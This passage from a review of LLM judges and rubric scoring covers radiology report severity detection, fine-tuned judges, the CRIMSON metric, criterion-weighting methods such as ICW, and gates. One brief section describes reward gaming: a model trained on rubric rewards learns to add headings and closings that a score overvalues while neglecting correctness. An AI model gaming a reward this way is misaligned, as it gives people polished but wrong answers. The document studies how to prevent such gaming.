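| LingShu-32B | 97.5% (−2.0) | 5.5% (−58.5) | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 96.0% (−4.0) | 52.5% (+29.5) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% (−1.0) | 9.0% (+1.0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.0% (+18.0) | 67.5% (+58.5) | −1.4 | 0.9 |

Despite the large swings in tolerance, GPT-5.1, Claude and Hulu-Med became only slightly better or worse at telling the two kinds of change apart. Their d′ values moved by 0.2 to 0.3, which could be chance. Only MedGemma clearly improved, and its one-call result was probably too low because the scoring rule counts an empty answer as wrong. LingShu clearly got worse.

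The measure is approximate because it assumes that both kinds of change produce bell curves of equal width. It is also unreliable for judges that miss almost nothing. Hulu-Med, for example, missed no dangerous changes with one call, so the calculation assumes half a miss. The two set-ups also differed in more than the number of calls, because only the second gave the judge specific criteria for each type of difference. Lu and colleagues think some of the errors by Gemini and LingShu may come from formatting mistakes passed from one call to the next.

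They estimate that this method costs twice as much as a single call. It could cost more for a report with many differences, since each difference needs its own rating.

Asking a judge to check its own work has a similar effect. When Popov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reread its list of errors and add any it had missed, the share of serious errors it found rose from 74.7% to 80.3%, but the share of its serious ratings that were right fell from 63.5% to 59.4%. Merging reports from three different models raised both figures, to 82.0% and 70.6%, but costs about $1,720 for 10,000 segments, compared with $85 for GPT-5.4 alone.

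### Training on labelled pairs

Developers can also fine-tune a judge, which means training it further on examples of the task. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and MedGemma-4B, on 4,000 pairs of reports. To make the pairs, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two altered versions of each of 2,000 real chest X-ray reports, one with a dangerous change and one with a harmless change.

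The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the correct list of errors and severity labels. The second, direct preference optimization, paired each correct label with the opposite one and made the correct label more likely relative to the wrong one.

Each cell below gives the share of dangerous changes caught, then the share of harmless changes tolerated.

| Judge | Untrained | After the first stage | After both stages | d′, untrained | d′, after both stages |
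|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one call | 96.5% / 8.0% | 90.0% / 19.0% | 86.0% / 39.5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, separate calls | 95.5% / 9.0% | 84.0% / 52.0% | 78.5% / 70.5% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| MedGemma-4B, one call | 49.0% / 9.0% | 60.5% / 93.0% | 75.5% / 80.0% | −1.4 | 1.5 |
| MedGemma-4B, separate calls | 67.0% / 67.5% | 67.0% / 84.0% | 66.5% / 90.5% | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Training made every version better at telling the two kinds of change apart. But Qwen3-8B with separate calls missed 43 of the 200 dangerous changes after training, compared with 9 before. A hospital using it to choose which reports a radiologist should reread would have far fewer unnecessary rereadings but would miss nearly five times as many dangerous changes.

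The best trained judge from Lu and colleagues averaged 78.5% on the two measures, below the averages for LingShu-32B (81.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (87.8%) with one call. Their claim that the trained judges surpass medical models of 32 billion parameters, such as LingShu, is true with separate calls. The main advantage of the trained judges is that they are small and cheap to run.

### Who decides what the training labels should be?

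Claude wrote the altered reports to match labels chosen in advance, so a failed alteration puts a wrong label into the training data. According to the paper's main text, a clinician reviewed 400 of the pairs and flagged 28 (7%), but according to an appendix, the check covered 100 pairs. At a rate of 7%, about 280 of the full 4,000 pairs would be faulty.

Because of some of the faults, the second stage of training would have taught the model to prefer the wrong severity label. In one pair, the supposedly dangerous version was identical to the original. In two others, Claude turned a normal X-ray into one too distorted to interpret and labelled the change significant, but the clinician thought it should count as insignificant because it would lead only to a repeat scan.

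A bigger concern is that Claude studied the test pairs before writing the training pairs. Lu and colleagues had it describe what made a change dangerous or harmless in each category, and it worked from those descriptions. They told it not to copy or paraphrase the test pairs, which should prevent simple memorisation. But the training pairs still reflect this test's idea of what is serious, an advantage the untrained judges didn't have.

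Clinicians set the test labels and Claude did not grade the trained judges, so the result isn't circular. Lu and colleagues also tested the trained judges on the 50 easier Open-i pairs, which GPT-5.5 wrote and clinicians checked. Trained Qwen3-8B accepted 24 of 25 harmless changes, up from 19 before training, and still caught all 25 dangerous ones. This suggests the training carries over to other reports, but the gain is only five cases. A stronger test would use reports and severity labels from a hospital that had no part in designing the benchmark.

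Wang and colleagues compared model-written and human labels more directly by training one small translation-scoring model on each. GPT-4o wrote the model labels, using the five-point scale and cut-off. On Chinese–English, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels correlated better with human scores overall (.513 against .470), and its lead was larger on the worst translations. On the best translations, which were nearly flawless, its correlation was −.157, so it had a slight tendency to score the better ones lower. The model trained on human labels did little better there, at .019. On English–German, the model trained on human labels did better overall (.503 against .447).

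### CRIMSON, a metric with severity built in

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, worked with heart and chest radiologists to write detailed severity rules for chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.2 applies the rules, and a formula calculates the score:

1. GPT-5.2 lists the abnormal findings in the reference report and in the report it is grading. It gives each a weight, taking into account the patient's age and the reason for the scan.
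2. It matches the findings in the two reports and notes any that are missing, false or wrong in some detail.
3. The formula gives credit for matched findings and subtracts the weight of false ones.

The weights are 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that needs action but isn't urgent, 0.25 for one that is only worth recording, and 0 for one that is expected or harmless. Calcium in the aortic wall gets 0 in a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old, in whom it is unusual. A wrong detail carries a penalty of 0.5 if it could change treatment and no penalty otherwise.

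credit for a matched finding = weight × weight ÷ (weight + penalties for wrong details)

score = (total credit − total weight of false findings) ÷ total weight of findings in the reference

A perfect report scores 1. If the result is negative, a further step keeps it above −1.

Suppose the reference describes a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the heart and lungs, weight 1) and a lung nodule (weight 0.5).

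| Report | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both findings correct | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax on the wrong side, nodule correct | (0.67 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Nodule missing | 1 ÷ 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Pneumothorax missing | 0.5 ÷ 1.5 | 0.33 |

The formula rightly penalizes missing the pneumothorax more than missing the nodule. But it gives a smaller penalty for reporting the pneumothorax on the wrong side than for missing the nodule, although a doctor might then treat the wrong lung. Baharoon and colleagues argue that such a report still draws a radiologist's attention to the problem. This makes sense only if a radiologist will check the X-ray before anyone acts on the report.

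The CRIMSON paper tests the metric against six radiologists' counts of significant errors in four sets of 50 reports. CRIMSON's rank correlation with the counts was .61 to .71, which was higher than the older GREEN metric's on two sets and lower on the other two. The severity weights seem to help a little. A plain count of the errors CRIMSON found correlated at .72 to .74, and a weighted count at .77 to .80.

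Correlations of this kind partly reflect report length, because a report with more findings has more chances to be wrong. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, found that the number of findings in both reports correlated at .12 and .21 with the number of significant errors in two other collections. Length probably doesn't explain the gain from weighting, since it affects the unweighted count too.

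CRIMSON did best in two further tests that its developers built. In one, it ranked reports as radiologists did in all 30 cases, while GREEN did so in 10. The cases illustrate the principles CRIMSON was designed around, such as taking account of the patient's age, so this result is weak evidence that it is better in general. The other test used 100 pairs of reports rated by three radiologists, and CRIMSON's scores matched their preferences better than the other metrics did.

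Baharoon and colleagues also trained MedGemma to imitate the GPT-based version, so that hospitals could run it without sending reports elsewhere. GPT-5 labelled the 140,000 training pairs. When the trained model and a radiologist both found an error, they chose the same severity level 73.5% to 80.3% of the time, depending on which of the three radiologists it was compared with. The range for GPT-5.2 was 75.4% to 81.6%. These figures exclude any serious errors that the model missed.

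On Lu and colleagues' test, the MedGemma version of CRIMSON caught 75.0% of the dangerous changes and tolerated 80.5% of the harmless ones, using a cut-off chosen on the same pairs. Lu and colleagues trained their own MedGemma judge on only 4,000 pairs, and with one call it matched CRIMSON's average of 77.8%. This doesn't prove that 4,000 pairs are enough, because their training data drew on the test and CRIMSON's did not.

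A simple prompt can work better than a detailed scheme. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reports that two recent metrics with fine-grained error schemes did worse than GREEN on two benchmarks, while a prompt that asked directly for a score correlated best with experts. Fine-tuning and combining several judges each improved results further on the kinds of report used for training.

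### Better judgement or a different level of strictness?

The evidence for improving judgements of severity itself is clearest for training, because Lu and colleagues measured both missed dangers and false alarms, though the size of the benefit outside their benchmark is uncertain. Worked examples cost less to try and have been shown to help more models, but they have mostly helped judges find serious errors, and the benefit depends on the task. Merging several models' reports also improves detection but costs much more. There is little evidence that cut-offs or separate rating calls improve judgement in general.

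A change in strictness can still be useful. In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 reports, GPT-5.1 with separate calls would miss 50 dangerous reports instead of 15, but radiologists would reread 2,745 harmless reports instead of 5,175. That avoids about 69 unnecessary rereadings for each extra dangerous report missed. A research team comparing report generators might accept that tradeoff, but a hospital screening reports for patients probably would not.

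## How should the importance of each criterion enter the score?

Criteria that matter more should carry more weight. On six benchmarks, weights derived from comparing the criteria's importance improved a judge's choice between two responses by 1 to 4 percentage points over equal weights. But with weights alone, enough small merits can still outweigh a fatal error. A gate prevents this by failing any text in which the judge finds such an error, though a single false alarm can then fail a good text.

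### How equal weights fail

Many rubrics are lists of yes/no criteria. The judge decides whether a response meets each one, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets:

score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

Each *v* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each *w* is a criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which equal weights reward a wrong answer. A user asks for the capital of France. One response correctly says Paris, and the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing.

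| Criterion | Weight | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right city | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a heading | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a friendly closing | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The judge makes no mistake here. It notices the wrong city, but the formula deducts no more for that than for a missing heading.

Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. In a second example, three criteria reward a response for making the same recommendation. That response scores higher than a more informative one that explains both the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours. Splitting a minor quality into several criteria raises its total weight, perhaps unintentionally.

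### Points set by experts

The most direct remedy is to have experts decide how many points each criterion is worth. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, and a response with that fault loses those points. The score is the response's total points divided by the maximum it could have earned.

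Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe how this worked for an answer by DR. INFO, their company's medical assistant. The user's patient has haemophilia, a joint bleed and falling blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points | DR. INFO |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
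| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If the answer had told the user to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. This omission lowers the total by 20 points because the physicians wrote two criteria for it, one that awards points for giving the advice and one that deducts points for leaving it out.

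Other HealthBench criteria are less protective. In another of the company's examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis has a falling oxygen level, and DR. INFO's answer contains no early emergency referral. The answer still gets half marks, because the referral is worth 5 points and relevance is worth another 5. *OPD Before RL* (2026) lists some of the criteria for a question about neck pain from using a phone. An answer earns 6 points for advising the person to text less and call more, and loses 5 for not saying when numbness or worsening headaches need medical help. Many doctors would give the medical warning more weight than the texting advice.

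The treatment of negative scores also affects how much a serious error lowers a model's score. Ravichandran and colleagues' scoring code raises any negative score to 0, so a dangerous answer with a negative score counts the same as a useless one that scores 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages the conversation scores first and applies limits only to the average. Suppose a model scores −0.5 on one conversation and 0.7 on another. Its average is 0.10 under the official procedure but 0.35 if the code first raises the −0.5 to 0.

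The number of points a rubric gives each criterion can also account for much of the difference in scores between two groups of texts. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three students of Korean language and literature score 30 essays on a 100-point rubric that the three had helped to write. Essays by LLMs averaged 18.35 points more than essays by school students. Spelling conventions and suitably formal language accounted for 8.19 points of this gap, while the school students' essays did better on creative content. The rubric gives half its points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework it drew on. The LLM essays still scored higher under other weightings of the same marks.

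### Weights set by a model

Having experts set the weights is expensive, so developers often ask a model to do it. *Focal Reward* (2026) gave GPT-4o a question and its whole rubric and asked for one weight per criterion, with the weights adding up to 1.

This simple method has done little good. Yang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on six benchmarks of response pairs in which the better response was known. Compared with equal weights, it changed the share of correct choices by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. Asking for broad levels of importance instead of exact numbers worked better, with gains of 0.1 to 2.6 points. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, warns that weights assigned by a model can overemphasise secondary behaviours.

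Yang and colleagues suspect that a model struggles to weigh a whole list at once. Their alternative, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), asks it to compare only two criteria at a time:

1. A model reads the user's question, the full rubric and two of the criteria. It decides which of the two should cost more if a response fails it, or answers that neither should. It doesn't see any responses.
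2. The model makes the same comparison with the two criteria in the opposite order. A preference counts only if both answers agree, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.
3. A program records the results in a table. If criterion A beats criterion B, the entry for A against B is a fixed ratio, such as 3, and the entry for B against A is 1/3. If neither wins, both entries are 1.
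4. The program calculates the weights that best fit the table.
5. It then checks whether the comparisons contradict one another. If they contradict one another too much, the model repeats every comparison once, with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The program keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

For the question about France, naming the right city beats each of the other criteria, and those two tie:

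| | Right city | Heading | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right city | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, a set of numbers that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table. Here the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying the first row by these weights gives 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is three times 0.6. The other rows each give 0.6, which is three times 0.2. The correct answer now scores higher than the wrong one, 0.6 to 0.4.

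The multiplier, 3 in this case, is the eigenvalue λ. It equals the number of criteria, *K*, when the comparisons fit together perfectly, and is larger when they don't. The consistency check starts from this gap:

inconsistency = (λ − *K*) ÷ (*K* − 1)

The program divides the result by the average inconsistency of random tables of the same size so that it can use one threshold for short and long rubrics.

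If the model had contradicted itself by ranking the city above the heading, the heading above the closing, and the closing above the city, λ would be 4.33 and the inconsistency 0.67. Each weight would be 1/3, the same as if nobody had compared the criteria. Ranking the city first, the heading second and the closing third gives an inconsistency of only 0.07, with weights of about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. Some inconsistency remains because the method uses the same ratio for every preference. If the city counts three times as much as the heading, and the heading three times as much as the closing, the city should count nine times as much as the closing, but the table has three.

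### When minor criteria still win

Larger weights protect an essential criterion only while the minor ones are few. With a ratio of 3 and equally minor criteria, the scores are:

| Minor criteria | Correct answer that meets none of them | Wrong answer that meets them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3/7 (0.43) | 4/7 (0.57) |

With four minor criteria, the wrong answer wins again. In general, the correct answer wins only if the ratio is larger than the number of minor criteria. A ratio of 5 would fix this case, but the method would also give a ratio of 5 to slight preferences, because the comparisons only record which criterion matters more, not by how much. Since every entry in the table lies between 1/3 and 3, no criterion can weigh more than nine times as much as another, while some of the translation schemes described earlier weight a critical error 25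 or 100 times as heavily as a minor one.

The weights also don't reflect how badly a response fails. They depend only on the question and the rubric, and the judge answers each criterion with yes or no. If a criterion requires the correct dose of a drug, an answer of 11 mg instead of 10 mg loses as much as an answer of 100 mg. Yang and colleagues prompt the judge to fail any criterion that a response only partly meets, so a response loses the full weight of an essential criterion for a small lapse, and raising that weight makes the excessive penalty larger.

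### How much do better weights help?

Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with a tie counted as half. All the methods used the same criteria and the same yes/no verdicts.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model sets all weights at once | Best other method | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | .771 | .778 | .782 | .795 |
| ResearchQA | .583 | .589 | .610 | .612 |
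| JudgeBench | .762 | .770 | .772 | .783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | .740 | .731 | .760 | .769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | .805 | .802 | .816 | .818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | .720 | .723 | .756 | .762 |

ICW beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points, but its lead over the best other method was only 0.2 points on two of the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which favours their method, and they give no margins of error. The gain over equal weights is better supported than the lead over other methods, since it appeared with all five models they tried for comparing criteria. At every ratio they tested from 2 upwards, ICW also beat the best other method on average over four benchmarks.

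Comparing each pair of criteria in a separate prompt seems to improve accuracy. When the model compared all the pairs in one prompt, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from .783 to .758, slightly below the result for equal weights.

Reliable verdicts matter more than good weights. With equal weights, GPT-4.1 mini judged 58.9% of the JudgeBench pairs correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged 80.2% correctly. Using ICW instead of equal weights added 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

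The method also takes a lot of computation for long rubrics. Ten criteria need 90 comparisons and twenty need 380, and a second round doubles the number. With GPT-4.1 making the comparisons, the average question required between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input. A developer runs the comparisons only once per question, however many responses the judge then scores. Yang and colleagues add that in fields such as healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge to judge which criteria are important.

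### Fitting the weights to known verdicts

A developer who already has verdicts that the judge should match can calculate the weights from them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Autorubric* for a set of chemistry exam answers. The data recorded which criteria each answer met and its total mark, but not what each criterion was worth. A regression recovered weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions these weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the teaching assistants' marks.

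Verdicts on open-ended responses are harder to reproduce. The regression that Cao and colleagues used to estimate judges' implicit weights can also estimate weights from outside verdicts, which come from people, AI models or benchmark answer keys. The judge still compares two responses on each attribute, but the fitted weights determine how much each comparison counts towards the final verdict. Across 21 judges, average agreement with the outside verdicts on new pairs of responses rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

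They also tested whether a judge could get the same benefit from reading the important attributes in a rubric. For each judge and dataset, they picked the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. In one version, the prompt listed these six as criteria and the judge chose a winner. In the other, the judge compared the responses on each attribute, and they combined the results using fitted weights.

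| Judge | No help | Six attributes in a rubric | Six attributes with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Fitted weights beat the rubric by 1.75 to 2.80 points for three judges and made no real difference for Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the four. A judge given the right criteria can still weight them wrongly, though Qwen3.5-27B may have weighted them correctly.

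A few hundred labels can be enough to fit the weights. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, all four judges improved by 1.7 to 4.1 points, but with only 32, two of them got slightly worse. Estimating how much a critical error should lower the score may take many more labels. If 2% of pairs contain such an error, a set of 256 includes only about five of them, which is too few. The fitted weights also reproduce the priorities of whoever supplied the verdicts, so if those people preferred polished answers to correct ones, the judge's scores will favor polished answers too.

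### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A weight controls how much a verdict counts, but the verdict may depend only loosely on whether the response really meets the criterion. Suppose the weights for the question about France are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the judge accepts the wrong city half the time but never makes any other mistake. The wrong answer then scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, more than the 0.6 for the correct answer. For yes/no verdicts:

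influence = weight × (share of passes when the criterion is met − share of passes when it isn't)

Naming the right city therefore has an influence of only 0.3, less than the combined 0.4 of the heading and closing. An essential criterion that is hard to check can have less influence than trivial criteria that are easy to check.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in scores that express the judge's confidence. A criterion's score rises as the judge finds "yes" more probable relative to "no". For the small model Mistral-7B, responses that met a criterion scored 22 points higher on average than responses that didn't, but the standard deviation of this gap across criteria was about 9 points. Some criteria therefore had more influence than others with the same weight.

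Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap reduced the share of response groups that Mistral-7B ranked perfectly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies the random error in its scores. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share of perfectly ranked groups to 77.2%.

Fan and colleagues also found that the benchmark's official importance weights lowered this share in four of ten settings and raised it in four, while weights learned from labelled data raised it in nine. They conclude that importance isn't a reliable guide for setting weights. However, they defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each response meets. Under that standard, a heading counts as much as the right city, so weights that favour the right city will look mistaken whenever the two conflict.

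### What weights do in training

Developers also use rubric scores in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. With a wrong weight, the judge misranks responses and the model learns to write whatever the score overvalues.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how, if every criterion earns a fixed share of the reward regardless of difficulty, a model can earn reward by meeting the easy criteria instead of the one that matters. In the example about France, it would learn to add headings and closings.

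Yang and colleagues trained three small models with different weights and then measured how often each one's answers beat a set of reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Model's weights, averaged over several tries | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 37.7% |
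| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |

All three models did better when trained with ICW than with equal weights. But GPT-4.1 both compared the criteria and judged the final answers, so the trained models may have partly learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The weights in the fourth column also come from GPT-4.1, but without the pairwise comparisons, and they produce more than half of ICW's improvement over equal weights in every row.

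Other training experiments gave mixed results on whether importance weights from a model help. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trained agents to behave safely, one fixed set of weights for all tasks did as well as or slightly better than weights a judge wrote for each task, by 0.1 to 3.0 points on safety. In *MatrixReward* (2026), training with weights set in advance led to an average benchmark score of 60.2, compared with 63.0 for weights calculated from how the model's own responses differed on each criterion.

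*MetaRubric* (2026) combines the two ideas. Each criterion starts with a weight based on its level, one of four ranging from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication" (something a response must not do). During training, weight shifts towards criteria the model keeps failing, within limits meant to preserve the original priorities.

### Gates

A gate prevents any number of minor merits from making up for a fatal error. In the simplest kind, from *The Confident Liar* (2026), a judge gives a response three marks, each from 1 to 3, and a program adds them up. If the judge also flags a severe failure, such as invented evidence, the program replaces the total with 0.

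Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a more gradual gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual weighted sum, but it becomes 0 in either of these cases:

- at least one essential criterion scores below 0.5
- at least two essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1, which counts as partly met

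So one partly met essential criterion doesn't trigger the gate. In the example with four minor criteria, the wrong answer would fall from 4/7 to 0, and the correct answer would stay at 3/7.

Models trained with this reward scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. The reward also changed how the judge checks each criterion, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the gate contributed.

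A gate can also make a judge overweight small faults if it includes minor criteria. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tests AI agents on everyday tasks, most of them graded by GPT-6.1 Sol. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that support its choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files, so they got the same grade as an attempt that recommended a restaurant closed for the evening.

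The user asked for the files, so leaving them out is a real fault. But most people planning a dinner would much rather get the right restaurant without the files than a closed restaurant with them. The 29% pass rate on this task mainly measures whether agents name their sources.

The other danger is false alarms, which become more likely as the number of criteria grows, as with the radiology reports. The restaurant task has nine criteria. If all nine acted as gates and the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, 17% of perfect attempts would fail. If only three acted as gates, 6% would.

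Even a single gate can fail more good texts than bad ones when critical errors are rare. Suppose 10 texts in 1,000 contain a critical error, and the judge catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. The gate then fails 8 bad texts and about 20 good ones. If two checks were independent, failing a text only when both find a critical error would remove nearly all the false alarms but catch only 64% of the critical errors. In practice, a judge that repeats its own check often repeats its mistake, so false alarms and catches would both fall by less.

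Developers can find false alarms by reviewing every text the gate fails, and a narrow gate fails few texts. An audit for *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) found two false alarms. The gate had mistaken a legitimate negative number for an impossible count, and a missing field for a contradiction. Correcting these errors didn't change any scores.

### Scores calculated from the judge's labels

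Some systems use the judge only to assign labels and have a program calculate the score. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), the judge marks each of six criteria as pass or fail for every accounting task. A program then adds up weights the designers set in advance. In the standard rubric, choosing the right accounting treatment and choosing the right main account each count for 25% of the score. The judge can't change the weights, the pass mark or the gates. The benchmark keeps every verdict, so anyone can recalculate a score.

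This makes the cost of each error explicit, but the formula can still be a bad one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Report Imitation*, score ultrasound reports in this way. A judge compares the report with a list of findings visible in the images, in which a key finding has a weight of 3, an ordinary one 2 and an optional one 1. It labels findings that the report misses and statements that are wrong or unsupported. A program turns the labels into three scores out of 100 and combines them:

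overall score = 0.40 × omissions + 0.35 × wrong statements + 0.25 × unsupported statements

A report with no faults of a given kind scores 100 for that kind. If the images show one finding at each level, the formula gives these results:

| Report | Omissions | Wrong statements | Unsupported statements | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the optional finding | 83 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Misses only the key finding | 50 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
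| Blank | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Missing the key finding rightly lowers the score more than missing the optional one. But a blank report gets 60 because it contains no false statements. The four existing models in the study averaged between 49 and 55, so the formula scores a blank report above the average for any of them. The researchers' own model averaged 74. The overall score correlated at .70 with one radiologist's ratings of 30 of that model's reports, but a check on one model's reports can't show whether the formula scores very different reports fairly. The researchers also publish the three separate scores, which would make a blank report obvious.

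Reporting serious failures separately also avoids the need to find the perfect weight for them. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) weights numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times as much as the other criteria. This hardly changes the gap between systems, which is 0.103 on a two-point scale with these weights and 0.109 with equal ones. The researchers record critical failures outside the score so that high marks on other criteria can't offset them.
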